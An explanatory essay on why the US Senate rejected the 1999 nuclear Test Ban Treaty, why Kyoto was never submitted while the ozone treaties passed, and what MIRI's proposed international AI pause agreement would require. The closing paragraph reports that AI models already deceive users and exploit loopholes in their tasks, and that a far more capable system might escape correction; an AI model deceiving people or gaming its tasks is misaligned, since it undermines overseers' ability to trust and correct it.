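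Opponents also expected other countries to cheat. Clinton conceded that very small explosions at Russia's Arctic test site would be hard to detect. Since the United States would keep its word, opponents argued, the treaty would restrain only honest countries. Richard Perle, who had served under Reagan, compared it to the police and criminals signing an agreement to accept the same limits. Richard Lugar of Indiana objected that the treaty did not define a test. The newspaper-style column *politics and the test ban treaty* notes that Russia thought tiny "hydronuclear" explosions were legal, while the United States thought they were not.

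On this view the two-thirds rule worked as intended. Jay's point that a country cannot cancel a bargain at will applies most strongly to a bargain with no end date, like this treaty, which could not win even a majority. William Kristol and Robert Kagan pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *The Senate Republicans' Finest Hour* (1999) that polls favored the treaty, so Republicans thinking only of the next election would have voted for it.

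The senators' best evidence on the warheads came from the directors of the three weapons laboratories, and either side could quote them accurately. Testifying on 7 October, the directors said the country was heading into "uncharted waters" and they could not be sure the stewardship program would succeed. When Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, pressed them, they said they supported the treaty as long as Congress paid for the program in full and the Senate adopted the six safeguards. The next day they wrote jointly that they were "confident" they could maintain the deterrent without tests, though there could never be a guarantee.

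In the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Kimball argues that the treaty's opponents misunderstood what nuclear tests were for. The laboratories recorded about 830 defects in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993. They found fewer than 1 percent of these through nuclear tests and the rest by taking sample warheads apart. This is strong evidence against only half of the objection, because Lott had also said that the laboratories needed tests to check whether their repairs worked. Kimball replies that technicians can remake worn parts to the original design, which past tests had already shown to work. That solution depends on the laboratories resisting changes to the design.

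National Academies of Sciences panels reviewed both disputes in 2002 and 2012. Both panels concluded that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without test explosions if it paid for the necessary work. The country has gone more than thirty years without a test, and Schlesinger's prediction has not been borne out so far. The 2002 panel was more guarded about cheating. It judged that a country might hide a yield of up to one or two kilotons by setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Kimball himself puts the yield needed to learn much about a modern thermonuclear weapon at a few hundred tons, which is less than that, so the opponents had a valid point about verification, though a narrower one than they made on the floor. The 2012 panel found that monitoring had improved considerably.

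None of this later work was available in 1999, and the Senate had little time to study the earlier research. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had concluded in a 1995 report that the United States could maintain its arsenal under a permanent test ban.

The claim that the two-thirds rule worked as intended is weaker than the objections to the treaty. The rule is a safeguard mainly because it makes a president bargain with the other party. Clinton worked with Congress for months on the Chemical Weapons Convention and, as he put it in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, added "safeguard after safeguard after safeguard". The 1999 debate agreement left hardly any room for such bargaining. The rule also made it safe for Lott to call the vote, because he needed only 34 opponents to be sure of winning and Kyl had found them before the hearings began.

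### The case for party

The morning after the vote, John Isaacs, a longtime arms control lobbyist, gave the treaty supporters' explanation, describing the debate as "three parts politics for every one part substance" (Arms Control Association, *Damage Assessment*). He thought Republicans despised Clinton so much that they would accept harm to national security to hurt him. The Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial eight months earlier. During the treaty debate, Helms mocked him with an imaginary phone call in which Tony Blair, the British prime minister, sent his regards to Monica Lewinsky, the former White House intern at the center of the scandal (Swan 1999, in *Test Ban Aftermath*). Clinton called the vote "partisanship at its worst" (The Nation, *The Unthinkable*). But two days before the vote, he had written to the Senate's leaders that a significant number of senators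 had "honest disagreements" with the treaty (*Clinton Asks Senate to Postpone the Vote on CTBT October 12*, 1999).

The best evidence that the treaty fell to party is the vote on the motion to return to it. A senator could not defend voting for the motion on the treaty's merits, because its only effect was to bring on a vote that most of the Senate had asked to avoid. The 24 Republicans who had asked for delay all voted for it anyway, including Warner, who said that Republicans should never have to challenge their leader. Lott, the majority leader, was under pressure too. Conservatives had been furious with him for voting for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Deibel reports that Lott told Democrats he would not go through that again.

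The evidence on the treaty itself is less clear. The Chemical Weapons Convention had passed by 74 to 26 two years earlier, with the support of at least 29 Republicans. Lugar, Warner, Pete Domenici and Ted Stevens all voted for it, under the same president and majority leader, so dislike of Clinton can't be the whole reason they voted against the test ban. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* made the same argument at the time, naming Lugar, Domenici and two other Republicans whom nobody would call extremists. Lugar and Warner had the standing to act as endorsers, but both announced that they would vote no.

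The chemical treaty doesn't settle the question, though. Reagan's and George H. W. Bush's diplomats had negotiated it, and Bush had signed it, so Republicans in 1997 were approving their own party's work. American law already required the destruction of the country's chemical weapons, and the chemical industry lobbied for the treaty. The test ban concerned weapons the United States meant to keep. Clinton's impeachment also came between the two votes.

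A senator could also be sincere while following the party. Few senators knew much about warheads, and Lugar admitted that the ban had been "floating on the periphery of our concerns", even for members of the national security committees. Republicans learned about it largely from Kyl's briefing books and from Schlesinger, while Democrats heard from Nobel laureates and former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs. Warner said that much of what persuaded him was secret. Dorgan answered that Colin Powell and William Cohen, the defense secretary and a former Republican senator, had seen the same material and supported the treaty. The directors' doubts might have troubled some Democrats too, yet none voted no. If party colleagues choose the experts a senator hears, the senator's vote can be both honest and partisan, and roll-call records can't separate the two.

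After the vote, several Republican opponents said they still supported the moratorium on testing. Warner saw "no technical urgency" to resume, according to the State Department's International Information Programs. This position is consistent with the opponents' main objection, because a president can end a moratorium at any time, while the treaty was meant to last forever. Treaty supporters could still take it as proof that the reliability argument was an excuse.

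### The case for bad handling

Kimball and Bower both put much of the blame on the administration's late and thin campaign. Bower thinks strong leadership from the White House might have saved the treaty, while Kimball says nobody will ever know. Clinton praised the ban in two State of the Union addresses and collected endorsements from four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs. But he never named anyone to run the campaign, though he had done so for the expansion of NATO in 1998, and the impeachment and the war in Kosovo took up much of the following year. His public push began on 4 October, three weeks after Kyl had secured 34 votes against the treaty. Kimball estimates that in September supporters needed about 15 of the 20 to 25 undecided senators, which would mean they were already counting on about 52 votes, four more than they got.

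Deibel also criticizes the administration for settling on a permanent ban on all nuclear explosions without bringing Republican senators along. This meant asking them to be nearly certain about things nobody could be certain of. American negotiators had at first wanted an option to withdraw after ten years, permission for very small tests and an easier procedure for demanding inspections, but other governments refused. Thomas Graham, a former arms control official, said that countries without nuclear weapons would have responded to a ten-year test ban by asking for a ten-year Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which they had promised not to acquire such weapons. So the terms that might have won over moderate Republicans probably could not have been negotiated with other countries.

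The Chemical Weapons Convention best supports the handling argument, because Clinton nearly lost that treaty too. In September 1996, during the presidential campaign, the Republican candidate, Bob Dole, expressed doubts about it. Clinton's officials counted the votes and had the Senate withdraw it shortly before the scheduled vote. They then ran a serious campaign, gave Lott and Helms concessions, and won in April 1997. Bower credits the president's involvement and Lugar's quiet work on undecided colleagues. The delay made this campaign possible, and the administration could not get a delay for the Test Ban Treaty in 1999.

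The names on the Warner–Moynihan letter allow a rough test of whether a delay would have been enough to save the treaty. It had 48 votes, and Byrd would presumably have made 49. Twenty of the Republicans who signed the letter voted no, and if all of them had switched, the treaty would have had 69 votes, two more than it needed. But the letter says that Warner and Lugar opposed the treaty. Without those two, all the other eighteen would have had to switch, including Jeff Sessions of Alabama and Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania, who were unlikely to support a test ban. A few senators who didn't sign might also have been open to persuasion. Even so, a few more weeks would probably not have been enough without some change in the terms or conditions that won over Lugar or Warner.

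The treaty's supporters disagreed about this. Graham thought several months of hearings might have given the treaty a chance. Isaacs wanted at least six weeks but conceded that no amount of time would have helped if Republicans had decided to unite against it. Bunn, in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*, was more hopeful, and counted only a dozen or so Republicans as opposed in principle to treaty limits on American weapons. The 1963 test ban, he recalled, had also lacked two-thirds until Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, supported it, but the Republican leader in 1999 opposed the treaty.

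By 13 October everyone knew the treaty would fail, which probably made it easier for some Republicans to vote no. A yes vote would have angered their party without changing the result, so the final count may understate how many Republicans would have backed the treaty if their votes had mattered.

Clinton's refusal to promise a delay until 2001 looks like a mistake in hindsight, since he never brought the treaty back anyway. But a promise from Clinton might not have saved the treaty, because Kyl's group rejected nearly the same promise from Daschle. Kimball adds that it could have weakened the legal case that the United States, as a signatory, still had to respect the treaty's purpose. The administration made a clearer error earlier, when it and the Senate Democrats pressed for a vote without finding out how Republicans would vote. Obama's officials were more careful with New START.

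### The treaty since 1999

Republican opposition outlasted Clinton's presidency, which is some evidence that it was not only about him. The morning after the vote, Isaacs predicted that the treaty would pass easily if George W. Bush wanted it, but Bush's administration opposed ratification. It kept the moratorium, and in 2007 Bush's secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, repeated in a letter that the administration would not seek the Senate's consent (Nagan and Slemmens). In 2009 Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", then put his effort into New START. Trump's first administration declined to resubmit the treaty, and Biden, who had fought for it in 1999, supported it as president but did not ask for a vote.

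As of September 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 specific countries. Of these, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017.

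In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, although the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, found that later statements from the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify the order. Some people took the order to mean missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, denied any plan for explosions, and by late September 2026 there had been none. Experts whom Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use them to catch up.

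The dispute over hidden tests has also come back. American officials accuse China of secretly testing nuclear weapons in cavities that muffle the blast. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States has set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognize such a test.

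## Why Kyoto never reached the Senate while other environmental treaties passed

No president ever sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, so no roll call shows how it would have fared. The closest substitute is a resolution the Senate passed 95 to 0 in July 1997, five months before diplomats finished the protocol. Supporters and opponents of Kyoto both cited that vote as evidence for their side.

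### The climate convention of 1992

Kyoto added to an older treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which George H. W. Bush signed in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The Senate consented to ratification on 7 October. Six days later the United States became the first industrialized country to ratify the convention, as Bush (1992) noted in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*.

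The convention passed easily because it required very little. Countries had to report their emissions and draw up plans to limit them. Industrialized countries aimed to return to 1990 levels by 2000 but were not legally required to. According to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, European governments had wanted specific targets like those in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but the United States refused, largely because of the projected cost.

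The Congressional Record's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992) shows that the parties already disagreed about emissions targets. Republicans such as Trent Lott praised Bush for keeping targets out of the convention. Democrats such as Al Gore and Joseph Biden regretted their absence but supported the convention as a first step. Larry Craig, an Idaho Republican, cited Gore's own figures against him. Gore had said that even if every industrial country halved its emissions, world emissions would rise by 250 percent by 2030 if developing countries continued as they were.

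Mitch McConnell worried that a later president might reinterpret the convention's aim as a binding commitment. He raised this with Claiborne Pell, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, which led the committee to state that binding targets should come back to the Senate. The resolution of ratification had no conditions. Senators voted by standing, and the Congressional Record gives neither a tally nor names. Later accounts, including *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026), call the vote unanimous, which may be right but isn't in the Record.

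### The two tests of Byrd-Hagel

In 1995 the convention's members met in Berlin and agreed to negotiate firmer commitments for the industrialized countries. The agreement, called the Berlin Mandate, required no new commitments from developing countries, including China and India. The next year Timothy Wirth, the undersecretary of state, said the United States wanted the new limits to be legally binding.

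The Senate responded with a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, Nebraska Republican. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) had no legal force. It advised that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that failed either of two tests:

1. If the agreement set new limits for industrialized countries, it also had to set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period".
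2. The agreement must not cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

The resolution's 65 sponsors were 45 of the 55 Republicans and 20 of the 45 Democrats. Several of these Democrats came from states that produced coal, oil or cars, among them Wendell Ford of Kentucky, John Breaux of Louisiana and Carl Levin of Michigan. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of labor unions, estimated that the draft treaty would eliminate at least 1.25 million American jobs. It sided with the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Farm Bureau against the treaty, so a Democrat could oppose it without offending the unions.

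Byrd accepted that people were changing the climate. In the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), he calls the Berlin exemption a "fundamental blunder" because factories would move to countries without limits and keep polluting there. He would have accepted a modest first commitment from developing countries, and since the resolution said "limit or reduce", slower growth in emissions would have counted as a limit.

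The protocol that negotiators finished on 11 December 1997 failed the first test because its targets applied only to industrialized countries. It set legally binding targets for six greenhouse gases, including an American target of 7 percent below 1990 levels (Fletcher, *Global Climate Change Treaty*, 1998). Six senators from both parties, including Hagel, had joined the American delegation (Byrd, *Global Climate Change*, Congressional Record, 1998). But the Berlin Mandate had already ruled out the commitments from developing countries that the Senate wanted. Developing countries argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first. As with a ten-year test ban, other governments would not accept the term that might have won over senators.

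Whether Kyoto failed the second test was a matter of opinion. In July 1997 Janet Yellen, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told a House committee that the administration's attempt to model the costs had not worked. In 1998 the council estimated that the costs would be small, but it assumed that American companies could buy cheap emission cuts abroad, including from developing countries. Whether Kyoto passed the second test therefore depended partly on whether it passed the first.

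### Clinton's signature and Bush's rejection

The United States signed the protocol on 12 November 1998, although the resolution had advised against signing such an agreement. Clinton said he would not submit it to the Senate until important developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully. That week Argentina and Kazakhstan offered to accept targets, but China and India did not. In April 2000 the administration was still trying to make Kyoto acceptable to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000).

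Some of Kyoto's opponents wanted a vote more than Clinton did. Jesse Helms held back the Test Ban Treaty partly to make Clinton submit the protocol to the Senate, presumably so that he could defeat it there. Clinton never submitted it, and so avoided a public rejection like the Senate's 1999 vote against the test ban.

George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in a letter of 13 March 2001 to Hagel, Helms, Craig and Pat Roberts of Kansas, all sponsors of the 1997 resolution. Following the resolution's two tests, he wrote that Kyoto exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He also cited the Senate's 95–0 vote for the resolution. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

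Later events gave the first test some support. Hagel had predicted that China would pass the United States as the largest emitter by 2015. In *Kyoto Anniversary*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the protocol, noted in 2007 that China had already caught up.

### What the 95 votes meant

Senators who wanted strong limits on emissions also voted for Byrd-Hagel, which suggests that the unanimous vote hid a party split. John Kerry called the sponsors a "strange hybrid" because some of them wanted no treaty at all. He described the resolution as "a question of negotiating tactics", about how to reduce emissions rather than whether to. Joe Lieberman, then a Democrat, thought it was compatible with the Berlin Mandate, provided that developing countries accepted numerical targets before the end of the period. Hagel, however, said the science was inconclusive and that he opposed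 any form of emissions trading, in which countries buy and sell the right to emit. Kerry thought such trading was vital for keeping costs down.

The two sides later used the vote for opposite purposes. In October 1997, one senator defended Clinton's negotiating position as "completely within the framework" of the resolution, while another cited the resolution as an "unequivocal stand against this treaty" (both in the Congressional Record).

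This reading is correct that the 95 senators disagreed about climate policy. It doesn't follow, though, that the Democrats would have voted for Kyoto. Kerry would have allowed poorer countries extra years to reach their targets, but he still wanted every country to make "a legally binding commitment by a date certain". Kyoto set no such date for China or India, so it failed both Kerry's version of the test and Hagel's.

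Republicans held 55 seats, enough to defeat Kyoto on their own. Democratic objections still mattered, because Clinton would have needed 22 Republicans even with all 45 Democrats, and one more for each Democrat from a coal or car state who opposed the treaty.

### When the parties divided

Polls suggest that the public began to divide by party around the time of the Kyoto talks. Jon Krosnick and his colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the national debate in the fall of 1997 and found that strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart, though overall opinion had barely changed. In Gallup's 1998 poll, just under half of each party's supporters said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. Most of the gap came from Democrats becoming more convinced.

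In Congress the split took longer to become complete:

| Year | Vote | Result | Republicans for | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Senate, bill to cap emissions | 43–55 | 6 | About 10 |
| 2008 | Senate, cloture on a bill to cap emissions | 48–36, 60 needed | 7 | 4 |
| 2009 | House, bill to cap emissions | 219–212 | 8 | 44 |
| 2022 | Senate, Inflation Reduction Act, with large clean energy subsidies | 51–50 | 0 | 0 |

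Most Republicans opposed a cap from the start, and the table shows the exceptions in both parties disappearing. The Democrats Byrd and Levin voted against the 2003 bill, whose main Republican author was John McCain. John Warner of Virginia, a Republican sponsor of Byrd-Hagel, co-wrote the 2008 bill. After the House vote of 2009, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina worked on a Senate version with Kerry and Lieberman, but he pulled out in the spring of 2010 and the bill never reached a vote. The 2022 law paid for clean energy instead of limiting emissions, and it still got no Republican votes.

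People continued to cite the 1997 Byrd-Hagel resolution as the parties moved apart. In 2005 the Senate adopted another nonbinding resolution, which called for mandatory limits on emissions, and supporters of limits argued that it had replaced Byrd-Hagel. Pete Domenici of New Mexico, a Republican who had sponsored the 1997 resolution, was one of the two senators who wrote the 2005 one. *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* (Lieberman 2009), published before the Copenhagen climate conference, still described the 1997 resolution as American policy.

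By then, meeting the first test would probably not have been enough. China has set targets for itself under the Paris Agreement, yet few Republican senators have come to support it. They can object that China chose weak targets, but in 1997 a treaty with modest Chinese commitments would have satisfied Byrd.

### The Montreal Protocol

In March 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the Montreal Protocol, which Ronald Reagan's administration had helped negotiate the year before. The treaty required industrialized countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

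The American chemical industry had fought limits on CFCs for years. The United States had banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, while many other countries kept making them, and companies expected more American rules. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits. A treaty would bind its foreign competitors too, and DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply. On a strict reading, this would have failed the first Byrd-Hagel test, because their commitments did not fall within the same period as those of developed countries. But they did have commitments, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

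In 1992 some senators wanted a climate treaty to follow the example of the limits on CFCs, which the United States had accepted first and other countries later. McConnell replied that nothing suggested developing countries would later accept limits on carbon dioxide. Lott pointed out that carbon dioxide comes from millions of homes, cars and small businesses. Only a handful of companies made CFCs, so governments could control the chemicals at the factory.

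### The Kigali Amendment

Companies replaced many of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. In October 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. Some Republicans asked Trump to send the amendment to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). Biden submitted it in 2021.

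The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022) shows 21 Republicans in favor, including McConnell, Graham and Marco Rubio. With 96 senators voting, the treaty needed 64 votes, at least 16 of them from Republicans.

Businesses lobbied for the Kigali Amendment. Manufacturers had already spent billions of dollars on replacements for HFCs, according to one of their representatives (WYSU, 2022), and wanted to sell them abroad. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned senators that it might count the vote in its annual scorecard, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*. An industry study forecast 33,000 more manufacturing jobs by 2027.

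Congress had also passed the necessary law before the Senate voted on the treaty. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, part of a spending bill that Trump signed in December 2020, required the Environmental Protection Agency to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, the senior Republican on the environment committee, said on the day of the vote that the treaty needed no further legislation and gave the agency no new powers. The law covered almost the same chemicals as the treaty, on the same schedule, so senators who voted yes were accepting limits that American companies already had to meet.

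Even so, a Republican could support the law and oppose the treaty. John Barrasso chaired the committee that developed the 2020 law but voted against Kigali, and he later introduced the No Climate Treaties Act.

China was the main difficulty with Kigali. The Montreal Protocol treats it as a developing country, so under Kigali it has to cut HFCs by 80 percent by 2045, nine years after the final American deadline. The Foreign Relations Committee had approved the amendment without opposition in May 2022, but some Republicans later became uneasy about China's terms, according to ABC 17 News' *Senate approves treaty to combat climate crisis*. Mike Lee of Utah and Dan Sullivan of Alaska proposed a declaration that China is not a developing country, with a condition requiring the secretary of state to propose that the protocol's members stop listing it as one. The Senate adopted their proposal 96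 to 0.

The condition required only a proposal, so it could not delay ratification or change China's obligations. Lee and Sullivan still voted against the treaty, along with 25 other Republicans who had just voted for their condition. The condition may have made a yes vote easier to defend at home for some of the 21 Republicans who supported the treaty. Conservative groups were campaigning against Kigali, and Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Statement on the Passage of the Kigali Amendment* describes it as a consumer tax on air conditioning that favored China.

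### What separated the treaties

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Kigali Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American obligation | Halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s | Cut emissions to 7% below 1990 levels | Cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 |
| Developing countries | Same cuts, ten years later | No targets | Later cuts, 80% by 2045 for China |
| Substitutes | Close to market | Few at a similar cost | On the market |
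| American industry | Largest producer in favor | Mostly opposed | Mostly in favor |
| Senate | 83–0 | Never submitted | 69–27 |

Kyoto differed from the two ozone agreements in every respect considered here, so three cases aren't enough to determine how much each difference mattered. The differences are also connected. American companies already faced limits on HFCs and expected more limits on CFCs, so the ozone agreements extended those limits to their foreign competitors. Kyoto would have imposed new limits on American companies while exempting some of their competitors. Cheap substitutes made both ozone agreements affordable, and the companies that made the substitutes lobbied for the agreements.

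Senators twice accepted later deadlines for poorer countries when the cost at home was low. That suggests the first Byrd-Hagel test was partly about cost, since an exemption for China matters much more to an industry that has to make expensive cuts.

The two ozone votes give a rough idea of how polarization affected Republican support. Both agreements had industry backing and affordable substitutes, and both gave developing countries extra time. Every Republican who voted on the Montreal Protocol in 1988 supported it, while only 21 of 48 voted for the Kigali Amendment in 2022. Polarization is not the only possible reason for the drop, because a Republican president had submitted Montreal and China had become a much stronger rival by 2022. Still, the drop is large for a treaty that industry wanted and that required nothing new of American companies.

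Low cost did not guarantee approval either. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which Clinton sent to the Senate in 1993, sets no emission limits. It requires countries to share fairly the benefits of using genetic resources, such as those in plants that drug companies study. The Senate has never approved it, and Groves lists it among the treaties he thinks senators should keep rejecting.

### Leaving the climate convention, and returning

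On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from more than 60 international agreements and organizations, including the 1992 climate convention. His memorandum defined withdrawal from United Nations bodies as ending participation or funding, which Just Security soon noted was not quite a formal exit. A formal withdrawal takes effect one year after notice, and the EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported in November that the exit was due in 2027. No other country has left the convention.

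A later president who wants to rejoin the convention would first have to settle whether the Senate must vote again. Nevitt and Patel set out three routes described by the law professor Jean Galbraith: the president could ask the Senate to consent again, rejoin by executive agreement, or rely on the Senate's 1992 consent. They think the third is the most likely and is legally sound, because the 1992 resolution set no time limit and did not require continuous membership. On that view, the country could rejoin 90 days after depositing a new instrument.

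Other lawyers argue that the Senate's consent lapses when the country leaves a treaty, according to E&E News' *Trump quits pivotal 1992 climate treaty*. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question and may never do so. Climate law scholar Michael Gerrard told Inside Climate News (*As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*) that courts might treat rejoining as a political question, as the Supreme Court did with Carter's withdrawal from the Taiwan treaty. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that cancels the 1992 consent. A president who wanted to rejoin would veto it, so supporters would probably have to pass it before that president took office.

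If the Senate had to vote again, the convention would probably struggle to win two-thirds, although it contains no binding targets. Twenty-seven senators voted against the Kigali Amendment even though the Chamber of Commerce supported it.

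## What an AI pause agreement would ask, and how opinion on it divides

An agreement to pause AI would require far more of the United States than the 1992 climate convention, which set no binding limits. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Companies could keep running their existing systems.

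Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide these terms among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons, so senators might not vote on all of them at once. The researchers also describe a staged version that starts with transparency measures and adds the more burdensome duties later.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft limits how much computing can go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered both. The draft would therefore roll back training as well as pause it, since companies would have to train smaller models than the ones they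 already sell.

Governments would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized, expensive chips, and few companies can make them. Coalition members would find the chips that already exist, follow new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

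An H100 performs about 10^15 of these operations a second, so under that allowance, 16 of them running at half speed would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. A small unregistered cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily but could hardly reach the upper one.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, to tell whether a company was training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later make some of these inspections unnecessary. They reject voluntary registration of existing chips because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding some.

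### Limits on research

Limiting computing would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

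The draft therefore prohibits research that leads toward superintelligence or that would help people defeat the inspections. It allows specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so governments could watch for it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

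The draft's research ban is probably its hardest part to carry out in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the government's restrictions on publishing some nuclear research as a precedent, but the AI ban would cover a large commercial field. Researchers would challenge it under the First Amendment, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

### Countries that stay out

A country outside the agreement could undo the pause for everyone, so the draft cuts such countries off from AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them works toward superintelligence anyway, members can start with diplomacy and sanctions and go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. Members don't all have to join in, but each must assist reasonable measures by others or at least not obstruct them.

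Senators would ask whether this could lead to war. In 1919 opponents of the League of Nations similarly complained that membership might commit American troops without a vote of Congress. The option of merely not impeding others would help answer this concern, though China would have the same right to act against a third country, perhaps an American ally.

### How a pause would end

Scher and colleagues would lift the limits once alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that its methods worked. They think this could take decades, and they leave the exact conditions open.

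Arms and environmental treaties offer little guidance on when an AI pause should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed a set of them, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, START and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none included conditions for ending once its purpose was achieved. They mostly set out how a single country may leave.

Finke compares several ways to end or loosen a pause. A fixed term is easy to check and has good precedents, but companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the time preparing to race. Experts could judge the danger more accurately, but a government might not accept their verdict, especially if it cared more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or the reverse. Finke recommends a mixture in which the agreement would set up a new organization at the start and run for a fixed period, after which the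 organization would specify when development could safely resume.

A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to catch up. Members would need time to respond, and the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months. The notice period is short but not unusual, since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months.

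Some opponents of the Test Ban Treaty objected in 1999 that it had no end date. Setting a fixed period for an AI pause would partly address a similar complaint, but senators would still be consenting to limits without knowing what it would take to lift them. The Senate accepted something similar in the Montreal Protocol's adjustable limits, though those affect a few chemicals and not a leading industry.

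### The duties beside those of earlier treaties

| Matter | MIRI's draft | Earlier treaties | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors in data centers, checks on training methods | New START inspectors visited military bases | Companies own the sites and the secrets |
| Private firms | Capped training, forbidden research | Montreal and Kigali limited chemicals | Chemical companies had substitutes to sell |
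| China | Same limits as the United States, and a seat on the council that runs the agreement | No targets under Kyoto, later deadlines under Kigali | The United States gives up a lead |
| Cost | Lost products, losses to industry and investors | Low for the test ban and Kigali, disputed for Kyoto | Falls on a fast-growing industry |

The draft would meet the first Byrd-Hagel test, because China would accept the same limits at the same time, but it would probably fail the second, on economic harm. Byrd wanted China included to protect American industry, but putting the same limits on both countries would end an American advantage in AI. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up that lead.

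Industry support helped the Senate approve the ozone agreements, and AI companies have been more open to limits than coal companies were in 1997. In September 2026 major AI companies called for a slowdown and more oversight. But a company can favor a slowdown without accepting a limit below the size of its existing models, and companies that make chips or build data centers would have less reason to agree. Heavy investment in data centers was also lifting the economy that fall, according to the Reuters report *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026).

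### The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause start from the fact that developers train AI models by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, rather than writing their behavior line by line. Researchers can't reliably say why a model made a choice or how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that models already deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to stop them. If a system far more capable than people behaved this way, people might have no chance to correct it. Many experts put the risk of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, which Scher and colleagues think is too high for any government to accept.

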